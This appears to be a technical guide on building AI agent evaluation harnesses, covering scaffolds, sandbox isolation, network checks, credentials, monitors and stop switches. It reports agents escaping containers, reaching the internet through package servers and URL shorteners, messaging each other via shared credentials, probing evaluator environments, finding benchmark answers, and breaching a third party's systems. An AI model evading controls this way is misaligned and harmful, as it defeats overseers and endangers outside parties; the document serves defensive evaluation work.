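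Retrying everything creates a bias in the other direction. The UK AI Security Institute warns that when a bug in the agent affects only some inputs, retries give the agent more chances to succeed on those inputs. For example, an agent might solve 30% of its scenarios and, in half of its failures, crash the sandbox by filling up the memory. If the harness allows one retry after a crash, the agent gets a second attempt in 35% of cases and succeeds in 30% of those, which raises its score to 40.5%.

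The harness should therefore treat an error according to its cause, with rules that the evaluator fixes before seeing any scores.

| What happened | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| The provider returns a rate-limit or server error, or the network drops | Retry the call within the run and leave the wait out of the agent's working time |
| The sandbox never starts, or its host machine dies | Restart the run a fixed number of times, then exclude and report it |
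| A command times out or lacks permission | Pass the message to the model and continue |
| The agent uses up its time, tokens or calls | Score what it has produced |
| The agent's own commands exhaust the memory or break the sandbox | Count the run, without a retry |
| The model writes a malformed tool call | Pass the error to the model, and count the outcome |
| The model or a provider's filter refuses | Count it in a separate category, without a retry |
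| The scorer crashes | Repair the scorer and score the saved outcome again |

Malformed calls need a closer look, because a badly written scaffold can cause them. In *SpatialBench*, a benchmark of biological data analysis, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that two Grok models made about seven format errors per run while GPT-5.2 made none. They attributed the errors to the models only after checking by hand that unclear prompts and infrastructure bugs were not responsible.

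Some faults never appear as errors. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold may hit a rate limit, fail to report it and return nothing, which the harness then records as a wrong answer. Counting empty answers and unusually short runs for each provider is an easy way to find these cases. Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first failed run unless the evaluator allows a certain number or share of failures. A limit of 1% or 2% seems reasonable for a published result, given the effect of a 4% failure rate.

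### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a well-documented attempt to run many agents through one orchestrator. Kapoor and colleagues built it because every agent benchmark came with its own software, and a single benchmark could take weeks if its tasks ran one after another.

HAL requires a scaffold only to expose one Python function, `run`, which receives the tasks and returns the answers. The benchmark supplies the files and the scoring code. The evaluator can execute runs directly on a local machine (with no isolation, for development), in Docker containers, or on hundreds of virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. LiteLLM connects the agents to the model providers, and a logging tool called Weave records each call centrally with its task, tokens and cost. The harness also creates the machines, enforces time limits, copies out the results and deletes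 everything afterwards.

Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, and using parallel machines cut the time from weeks to hours. An evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate live websites. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that testing it there would cost about $20,000.

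Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. The most expensive run was among the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost on only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was among them on seven. Higher reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those 21 include ties, and the budget allowed only one run for most configurations, without confidence intervals, so this last finding is weaker than it sounds. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date.

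The transcripts were at least as informative as the scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent to have a language model search them for particular kinds of behaviour. In eight cases, agents found a benchmark's answers online, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which scores zero, the same as giving no answer. The search also showed that a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard the results.

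The most relevant finding for an orchestrator is about obstacles such as crashed browsers and missing packages. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, 40% of failed runs hit at least one obstacle, compared with 11% of successful runs. The obstacles may not have caused the failures, because an agent might have failed later anyway. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of Docent's labels by hand, but not its labels for these obstacles. Even so, the difference suggests that broken infrastructure causes some of the failures that benchmarks count as lack of ability.

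### How far the scaffold moves a score

HAL's results also depended on the scaffold. Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench, although the general-purpose one was usually cheaper to run. Claude and OpenAI models did better with different scaffolds on Online Mind2Web.

Workman and colleagues measured a larger effect. On SpatialBench's 146 problems, with three attempts at each, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with an agent from the company LatchBio. The scaffold also affected Opus 4.5's lead over the smaller Sonnet 4.5, which was 10 points with the basic scaffold and 3 with Claude Code. However, Workman and colleagues work at LatchBio, and its agent may suit these problems because the same people know both the agent and the problems.

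A2E's broader comparison covers nine scaffolds (which its documentation calls "harnesses") and two models. All nine scaffolds had the same tools and the same limits on steps and time. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the nine, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 63.0–76.5 | 40.7–54.3 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 37.9–82.7 | 23.7–62.3 |
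| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 56.4–58.1 | 5.8–38.5 |

The τ²-bench scores cover only runs with a usable record, and judging by the percentages, the number of such runs differed between scaffolds. If the agents attempted each task once, GPT-5.6 Sol's 82.67% with the scaffold Agno fits only 62 passes out of 75 runs, and its 63.73% with LangGraph fits only 65 out of 102. LangGraph would then have solved more tasks but scored 19 points lower, because the scores exclude runs without a usable record. On DeepSearchQA, GLM-5.3 scored between 33% and 39% with four scaffolds and 13% or less with the other five. This gap looks more like a fault in how those five connect to the model than a difference in scaffold quality.

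Terminal-Bench gives the cleanest comparison because every scaffold was run on the same 81 tasks. The best scaffold solved 11 more tasks than the worst. Part of that gap is probably noise, because a score from 81 single attempts has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and the highest and lowest of nine scores would be well apart by chance alone.

One pair of transcripts shows how a scaffold can change what a model does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on a task to repair and install a Python package under both Google's scaffold and LangGraph. Under Google's scaffold, it ran six inspection commands and never began the repair. Under LangGraph, it patched, built and installed the package but ran out of time before the final tests.

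### When to fix the scaffold

A shared scaffold is the right choice when only the model should change, such as when an evaluator ranks models or tracks progress between releases. The scaffold should be simple, and its version should stay fixed so that improvements in the scaffold aren't mistaken for improvements in the model. A shared scaffold can still favor some models, because developers train models with particular tools and prompt formats, and the scaffold may resemble one developer's more than another's.

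Evaluators should test each model with its own best scaffold when they want to know what the model can do or what a customer will get. Safety evaluations are usually about what the model can do. A low score with a basic scaffold is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because someone else may build a better scaffold. A better scaffold added 23 points on SpatialBench, and GPT-5.5 also scored higher on Harbor-Index with OpenAI's own agent.

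The objection to this approach is that it rewards whoever spent longest tuning. Equal budgets for tokens, money and time reduce this advantage, and the published result should name the scaffold along with the model. The evaluator should also choose the scaffold on practice scenarios and measure it on different ones. For example, if nine scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of five points, the highest score would be about seven points too high on average.

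If the budget allows, it is best to test every model with both the stronger scaffold and the shared one, which doubles the example to 2,000 runs. If the budget covers only one, an evaluator should use the stronger scaffold to rule out a danger or the shared one to rank models.

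## Isolating the code that the model runs

A scaffold such as Claude Code is a complete program that normally runs on the same machine as the files it edits, so an evaluator who tests a model with it usually has to put the whole program in the sandbox. A simpler scaffold, such as Inspect's `react`, can run outside the sandbox and send commands into it. Where the scaffold runs affects what an agent can attack and what the harness can record. The evaluator also has to decide how strong the sandbox should be and how much memory, processing power and time each run gets.

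### Keeping the scaffold outside the sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs Inspect's own scaffolds outside the sandbox, and only their commands run inside it. The sandbox therefore needs no provider key, no connection to the model and no copy of the transcript. Each tool call passes through the harness before it takes effect, so the harness can block it or require a person's approval. OpenAI's guide *Sandbox Agents*, which calls the scaffold the "harness", recommends the same split for commercial agents because it keeps credentials, audit logs and human review outside any one container.

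This layout only works with scaffolds that can send their commands elsewhere. Inspect can also run other people's Python agents in its own process, but this is much less safe. According to AISI's *Agent Bridge* page, the agent's tools then run in that process too, with access to the host's network and files. AISI advises against this option with adversarial models.

### Running a complete agent inside the sandbox

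In the inside layout, the agent program runs in the sandbox and reaches the model through a proxy. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package runs Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI this way. Each model call takes four steps:

1. The agent program sends its request to an address inside the sandbox, where a small proxy accepts the same format as the provider's API.
2. The proxy relays the request to Inspect, outside the sandbox.
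3. Inspect calls the provider with its own key, records the exchange and returns the reply.
4. The agent program carries out any tool calls in the sandbox and puts the results in its next request.

The transcript still contains the tool calls and their results, but the results come from a program that shares a sandbox with the agent, and an agent with enough privileges could alter that program. If the program runs a command without reporting it to the model, the command never appears in the transcript. Any process in the sandbox can use the proxy, so a script that the agent writes can also call the model.

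The proxy's default settings also change the product under test. The proxy drops the agent program's settings for temperature, output length and reasoning effort. Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller model, and the proxy sends those to the model under test unless the evaluator maps them to another. The proxy also withholds web search and other tools that run on the provider's servers, because the sandbox's network rules don't apply there. These defaults are sensible for security, but an evaluator who wants to measure what customers get has to change several of them.

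An agent behind a proxy can still learn a lot about its environment. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026), researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. At first, it could reach only internal proxies for model APIs. It identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name from a username in the network settings, and worked out how AISI routes and authenticates its model calls. One API call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of AISI's research. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information.

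The prompt asked for this search, so the experiment shows what an agent can find but doesn't measure how often agents look without being asked. Inspect's proxy serves only models that the evaluator has chosen, which should keep model names from leaking. AISI also points out that removing every detail may not hide the test, because an unusually empty environment is itself a clue.

A third arrangement puts the agent and the task in separate sandboxes. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer, keeps the desktop and its applications in one sandbox and the agent in another. The agent can only request screenshots and actions. This protects the task's files from direct access and lets the same agent run on several benchmarks. The arrangement suits agents that work through a screen better than it suits coding agents, which are built to work on files on their own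 machine.

The outside layout is the better default for dangerous-capability tests because the harness controls every command. The inside layout is necessary for testing how a finished product behaves, and it requires a stronger sandbox and a proxy that gives access only to the chosen models.

### From an ordinary process to a separate network

Programs get access to files, memory and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone who takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. A sandbox's strength therefore depends largely on which kernel handles the agent's requests for access.

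| Isolation | What the agent shares with the host | Cost in speed and scale | Suitable evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel, files, network and the user's credentials | Almost none | Development with trusted code |
| Container | Kernel | Starts in seconds, many per machine | Routine tasks with low-risk models |
| Container with a filtered kernel | Kernel, but only behind a second one | Slower system calls, some incompatible programs | Untrusted code at large scale |
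| Small virtual machine | Hardware and the software that divides it | Fixed memory, some incompatible programs | Capable agents with a shell |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware and the software that divides it | More memory, slower start, more preparation | Other operating systems, cyber ranges |
| Separate physical network | Nothing, except what people carry across | Dedicated machines, manual updates | Tests where an escape would be unacceptable |

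Running the model's commands in an ordinary process does little to isolate them. METR's platform, Hawk, rejects Inspect's `local` option at every security level because the commands would run as the harness's own user, with access to its files and credentials.

A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel. Containers are popular because they start quickly and use little memory. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, fits about 15 containers on a server with 16 GB of memory, each ready in under 20 seconds.

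*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview broke out of each of the 18 container set-ups in SandboxEscapeBench at least once in five attempts. The researchers had deliberately put a known weakness in every set-up, so a patched and carefully configured container may still confine a model. But careless settings are common, and an evaluator can't rule out an undiscovered flaw in a shared kernel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends isolation by a hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) as the minimum, with a container inside it. SandboxEscapeBench was built this way, so an agent that escaped the container was still in a virtual machine.

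Ordinary containers block some requests to the kernel, while a filtered kernel such as gVisor handles the agent's requests itself. According to METR's *Isolation Levels* page, an attack written for the host's kernel therefore reaches gVisor's reimplementation instead. This can make a test of escape ability misleading, because some interfaces that an ordinary container locks appear open under gVisor, which only imitates them. METR advises judging such a test by whether the agent reached the host.

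A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the machine. METR's platform offers two kinds, Nitro and Kata. METR found that a simple loop in a Kata machine with half a processor could start about 35 programs a second on the most restricted network setting and 410 on the open one. Both settings use the same virtual machine, but the restricted one records each program start before allowing it, so most of the slowdown came from the logging. The slowdown disappeared when 64 loops ran at once.

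Incompatible software is often a bigger problem than reduced speed. Chromium's built-in sandbox fails on Nitro, 32-bit programs don't run by default, and none of METR's hardened options supports graphics processors. A task that depends on one of these will fail for every model, which a reference run under the same isolation would reveal. A microVM can also make some tasks safer to offer. According to the University of Cambridge's guidance on Docker's sandboxes, an agent that needs to build containers gets a separate Docker service inside the microVM and can't see or control the host's.

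A full virtual machine can run Windows or macOS and imitate a complete computer. It emulates more devices than a microVM, which adds code that can be attacked, so it isn't necessarily harder to escape. It also takes more work to prepare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) tested an agent on submitting an iPhone app from a macOS virtual machine, and the preparation, including accounts and logging, took about eight person-hours.

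A physically separate network has no cable or radio link through which an agent could leave. The evaluator has to run the model on that network, and therefore needs the model's weights. The evaluator also has to install the software beforehand. For machines on such networks, Inspect has an option that checks for every container image before the first run and stops if one is missing.

None of these kernel boundaries closes a network connection that the evaluator left open, as in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026.

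### Fresh sandboxes and trustworthy images

NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* page distinguishes three levels of isolation: cluster, benchmark and problem. The whole evaluation runs on the cluster, which can be a laptop or a shared group of servers. Each benchmark has a container for its own software, and each problem has its own sandbox.

The levels protect different things. If two runs share a sandbox, code from one can find the other's answers. If two benchmarks share an environment, one can install a package version that breaks the other. If the cluster also hosts an organisation's other work, code that escapes any sandbox can reach that work, even if the evaluator has separated the problems well.

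Every run should start from a fresh sandbox. *SeClaw* (2026), a benchmark of agent security, creates a container for each run and destroys it afterwards. METR also replaces the disk, the network rules and the DNS service. Creating sandboxes takes time, but Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox on GKE* shows how to keep a pool of them ready. The harness must then use each one for only one run. For evaluations too large for one machine, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* package creates a new cloud sandbox for each run while Inspect runs on the evaluator's computer.

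A folder that the sandbox shares with the host can undo this separation. An agent that can write to the folder might change the configuration file for later sandboxes and give a future run more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders in Docker sandboxes unless the evaluator explicitly allows them. Package caches and other services outside the sandbox can also carry state from one run to the next, and deleting the container doesn't clear them.

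A fresh sandbox is only as trustworthy as the image it starts from. A matching hash shows that the image hasn't changed, but not that it is safe. Building images from reviewed instructions and storing them in a registry that the evaluator controls is safer. Pinning an image to a hash also stops security updates, so somebody has to replace old images deliberately. The host needs updates too, and AISI warns that Inspect checks only whether Docker has the necessary features, not whether it is secure.

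Changing an image can also change the scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two coding models, describes repairs to some benchmark images and scorers. For example, some repairs were needed because limits on downloads from outside package registries had made scoring unreliable. Such repairs are reasonable, but scores from repaired and original images aren't directly comparable, so the record should include the hash of the image that ran.

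### How processor, memory and time limits change scores

A container system usually has one setting for the memory it guarantees a container and another for the amount at which it kills the container. When engineers at Anthropic first ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, they set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

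Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model and scaffold. These are the results for three of those settings.

| Upper limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
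| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

When agents had up to three times the recommended resources, the extra mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Agents could use approaches that needed more memory, which made the test easier.

A memory limit can favour some models over others. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others code the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

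The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be up to 1.5 points, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from Terminal-Bench.

Anthropic recommends separate values for guaranteed resources and the upper limit, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two values agree within noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2026) uses limits that its maintainers calibrated this way and an eight-hour time limit for every task. They treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version that requires new runs, but after correcting a scorer they only need to rescore the old runs.

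A sandbox can get less processor time than its limit allows when many sandboxes share a host. The example evaluation runs 50 sandboxes at once. If each should have one processor and 2 GB of memory, as in the login-log scenario, the host needs 50 processors and 100 GB. By default, Inspect allows two Docker sandboxes per processor, and Docker's processor setting is a maximum, not a guarantee. On a machine with 25 processors, all 50 sandboxes would start, but each would get only half a processor whenever all of them were busy. This matters most when the evaluation scores speed, so *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) takes its measurements on a dedicated machine with no other load.

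Benchmarks also differ in what they do when a run hits a limit. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs faster, allows 32 GiB of memory and still scores a run that the system kills for using more. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for coding agents, allows 4 GB and repeats runs after a container crash, with no separate rule for crashes that the agent caused.

Scorers also need to distinguish a program that runs past its deadline from a sandbox that stops responding. The first should count as a wrong answer, and the second should produce an error. AISI's *Sandboxes* page describes a field that records which one happened, though some sandbox types don't fill it in. A scorer that ignores the field will count both as wrong answers.

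### Placing three tasks on AISI's three axes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code, host covers how hard it is to escape from the sandbox to the underlying machine, and network covers which other systems the model can reach. AISI released this scheme in August 2025 with its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which has three plugins. The Docker Compose plugin runs containers on one machine, the Kubernetes plugin creates and removes them across a cluster, and the Proxmox plugin provides full virtual machines. The choice of plugin largely determines host isolation, but the evaluator still has to set the tooling and network isolation.

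| | Spreadsheet task | Coding task | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Python and file editing | Shell, editor and tests | Shell and security tools |
| Host | Container, with gVisor if available | gVisor or microVM | Full virtual machines |
| Network | None | None, with packages in the image | Only the machines in the range |
| Plugin | Docker Compose | Kubernetes | Proxmox |

The most useful precautions for the spreadsheet task are to copy every file into the sandbox beforehand and to give the sandbox no network access, because OpenAI's spreadsheet agent targeted a package server to get missing files. Either precaution would add more protection here than a hypervisor, since an ordinary container is usually enough for a task that looks this harmless.

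The coding task justifies a stronger boundary because the agent needs a shell and has to run whatever it writes. Network access affects the score as well as security, because solutions to public bugs are online. The coding-tool company Cursor compared SWE-bench Multilingual scores from its standard harness with scores from a stricter one that hid each project's later history and blocked almost all network access. The difference was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Cursor applied both restrictions together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

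A cyber range is a practice network of several machines that the agent tries to attack. It often needs Windows machines, and the task may allow the agent to take over a kernel, so every machine should have its own kernel. The agent's commands should enter through one attacking machine, and the range should have no route to any other network.

The outside layout works well here because the harness can call a hosted model while the range stays offline. But the harness is then the only system connected to both the range and the internet, so it should run on its own hardware, hold only the credentials the evaluation needs, and treat everything the range returns as hostile. If even that connection is too risky, the evaluator has to obtain the model's weights and run both the model and the harness on the separate network.

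## Placing limits, monitors and stop switches

An evaluator can stop an agent in other places besides the sandbox. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The table starts with controls on the model and moves outwards.

| Control | What it prevents | Who can alter it | How it fails |
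|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the model | Help with prohibited activity | The developer | The developer reduces them for the test, or they block the test itself |
| Instructions in the prompt | Violations by a model that follows them | The scenario's author | The model ignores them or argues that they don't apply |
| Approval of tool calls | A harmful command, before it runs | The evaluator | The reviewer misjudges the command or can't see what it will set off |
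| Sandbox rules | Access to the host and to other runs | The evaluator and anyone who controls the host | A setting is wrong, or the kernel or hypervisor has a flaw |
| Cluster firewall | Traffic to unapproved destinations | The infrastructure team | An approved destination passes the traffic on |
| Shared services, such as package mirrors | Direct contact with public registries and websites | The team that runs them and the vendor that updates them | The service fetches outside material for the agent or carries data between runs |
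| Credentials | Use of systems that the run doesn't need | Whoever issues them | They grant too much, or many runs share one |
| Monitors | Continuation of a violation that they recognise | The evaluator | They miss the violation or report it too late |
| Stop switches | Further damage once somebody has noticed | On-call staff | Nobody uses them, or programs keep running afterwards |

The agent should never be able to alter these controls. This is hardest to guarantee for network controls, because a compromised service may have permission to change firewall rules or open new connections.

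Instructions are easy to add and can work well. In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic replayed the point where Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company's website during an exercise. The model engaged with the site in about 69% of replays, counting visits that only read data. A notice from the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. Adding a registration record that showed the company was real made almost no difference (67%). Because this was one model in one situation, the result is a reason to include such an instruction but not to depend on it.

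A model can also bypass a restriction that is enforced only inside a tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. The firewall therefore has to block forbidden destinations too.

### Why "no internet" must cover indirect routes

The evaluation workloads in OpenAI's July incident had no direct internet access, but they could connect to an internal package server that could reach the internet. Agents found ways to make that server send requests for them, a kind of route OpenAI calls transitive. A sandbox is offline only if nothing it can reach will contact the internet on its behalf.

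The evaluator must therefore consider every system the sandbox can reach. Besides package mirrors, these may include web caches, DNS servers, the cloud provider's management interfaces, private links to other networks, and sandboxes with looser settings. Tools that run in the harness process or on the model provider's servers are also indirect routes.

A package mirror is much safer if it never fetches anything during a run. The evaluator can copy approved packages in advance and serve them as read-only files from a machine with no outbound access. But an agent may need a package that nobody expected, which can lower its score. If there are only a few scenarios, the evaluator can put the packages in the image instead of using a mirror.

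Web caches need the same distinction. A fixed collection of saved pages can work offline, but a cache that downloads missing pages is a filtered internet connection. Such a cache must also refuse requests that change anything, since agents at OpenAI used one in May to create a repository on Hugging Face. Anthropic took the simpler approach in October 2026 and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

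### How to verify the network before a run

Reading the configuration is not enough, because the running system may differ from it. A practical check needs a test server on the public internet that the evaluator controls:

1. Start a sandbox through the real orchestrator, with the image, account and network settings that the evaluation will use.
2. From inside it, try to contact the test server by name and by address, over both current versions of the internet protocol (IPv4 and IPv6).
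3. Ask each reachable service to fetch a page from the test server.
4. Read the test server's own logs, including its name-lookup logs. A request can get out even if the reply never gets back, and the sandbox would then show only an error.
5. Try to change the network rules with the credentials available in the sandbox.
6. Repeat the check in a sandbox with deliberately open access. If the check doesn't report that sandbox as open, it doesn't work.

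The harness should run this check before every evaluation and on every group of machines, since one group can have a setting that the others lack. It should not start the evaluation if any contact succeeds, and it should store the result with the runs. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from runs that it believed could have had internet access. The scan missed other runs that had access, one of which contained a fourth incident. A stored network check for each run could have identified them immediately.

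### Where to keep credentials

The model provider's key should stay outside the sandbox. If a program inside the sandbox has to call the model through a proxy, it can use a temporary token that works for one run, one model and a fixed budget. The harness should also collect result files from the sandbox itself, so that the sandbox never holds a credential for the artefact store.

Each run needs its own credentials for each service it uses, with as few rights as possible. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for its package server. The credential let agents write files that other runs could read, so they used it to leave each other messages without exploiting any vulnerability. Separate read-only credentials would have blocked this. Separate credentials also let staff see which run made a request and cut off one run without stopping the rest.

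Careful placement protects only the evaluator's own credentials. In the July incident, agents also found and used credentials that other people had exposed on the public internet. Blocking network access is the main defence against that.

### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic also follows them internally. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt. Anthropic chose cyber evaluations because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and consist of many thousands of runs.

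By default, the evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, and the API keys are kept outside the sandbox. The evaluator verifies this configuration before each evaluation. If a test of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

The evaluator also asks the model under test to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally it sits inside a second sandbox.

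Anthropic recommends doing this at length. A short test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a long evaluation is safe. If each attempt had a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular flaw, 100 attempts would have an 18% chance of finding it. An evaluation of 1,000 runs would have an 86% chance if the model tried equally hard in every run.

The remaining practices are to confirm that each challenge is solvable, to state the scope as instructions, and to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor receives the scope of the exercise. If a run violates that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

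### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's plan, also from August 2026, assumes that any workload, service or machine may be compromised. High-risk or untrusted code has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox should still face a firewall it can't change.

OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any shared service that could offer a less protected way out, and it has removed the package server from this environment. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program would need to touch, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work.

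The plan also changes what happens after an alert. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this change, responders traced an alert to an evaluation and let it continue.

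Even so, the example evaluation makes about 5,000 model calls and completes 100 runs in an hour. Paging someone can limit the damage, but only an automatic control can stop a single dangerous command before it runs.

OpenAI also planned a way to stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, so that staff don't have to find each run during an emergency. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that connects all the company's research workloads using a model and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission when the job next requests output. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier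 permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the engine refuses requests by default.

An agent in the example makes a call about every 36 seconds, so a 35-second delay allows roughly one more call per run. Cutting off the model doesn't end programs the agent has already started, so a complete stop also has to freeze or shut down the sandbox, close its network connections and revoke its credentials. Freezing is better when it is safe, because deleting the sandbox destroys evidence.

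The agent needs a stop switch too, and the abort command can be tested beforehand in one short run. In the fourth incident Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's systems.

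### The arithmetic of layers

If three controls each miss 5% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, all three miss the same action with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

If a shared fault disables all three controls in 1% of cases, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 1.012%, about 81 times what it would be without the shared fault. Adding a fourth control with the same failure rate and exposed to the same fault would reduce the chance of total failure only to 1.001%. Halving how often the shared fault occurs would roughly halve it.

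Two controls can easily share a fault. Two firewalls may use rules from the same faulty template, or one administrator's credential may open both. The same misleading explanation in a transcript may cause two monitors to make the same error. OpenAI's two network layers protect best if different people configure them and no single credential can alter both.

A shared fault also tends to affect a whole evaluation at once. If the controls miss 1% of dangerous actions on average, they might stop almost all of them in 99 evaluations and none in the hundredth. The average doesn't show this pattern, and testing the controls on one occasion is unlikely to reveal it.

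Repeated attempts weaken the calculation further. An agent that can try a control 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, gets past it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it can work through three such controls in turn, with 20 attempts at each, and keep its progress, it passes all of them about 26% of the time. Ending the run at the first clear violation prevents those extra attempts, provided the agent can't save its progress for a later run.

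### Why evaluators test with safeguards off

A cyber evaluation run with the usual safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards. When Anthropic applied the cyber classifiers of three released models to transcripts from the incidents, every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. A model that scored zero with the safeguards on might still be highly capable. The developer has to know the model's underlying ability, both to decide how strong the safeguards need to be and because someone may later find a way past them.

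"Safeguards off" can mean different things. The models in the July incidents lacked the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a release, but according to Anthropic they still had their safety training. The company also sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. An evaluation report should state which version the evaluator used.

The best argument for leaving more safeguards on is OpenAI's preliminary finding that its production scaffold and system prompt could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The report credits the ChatGPT scaffold in one place and the Codex scaffold in another. The finding also concerns what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. A prompt that encourages caution may make the model give up on permitted attacks too, which would lower its measured capability.

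Evaluators can test for this by running part of the library with and without the production prompt. If the solve rate stays the same, they can keep the prompt. With 250 runs in each group and a solve rate of 30%, the difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test could miss a small drop in performance.

Whatever the evaluator removes needs a replacement that does the same job without blocking the test:

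- Network isolation replaces the filter against cyber misuse. The model may attack, but it can reach only the practice targets.
- A precise scope in the prompt replaces the production instructions about staying within bounds.
- A monitor that knows the scope replaces the general reviewer of tool calls, which can't tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.
- On-call staff with a tested stop switch replace the monitoring that accompanies a public release.

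OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise treats sandboxing as the main control during research and protection against misuse at scale as a concern for external release. An evaluator who can't provide replacement controls should either postpone the test or leave the safeguards on and report the score as that of a safeguarded product.

### Blocking monitors and later review

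A blocking monitor checks each action before the harness carries it out. The classifier that Anthropic built after the July incidents blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Review after the run can't prevent anything in that run, and it may come much later. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026, until August.

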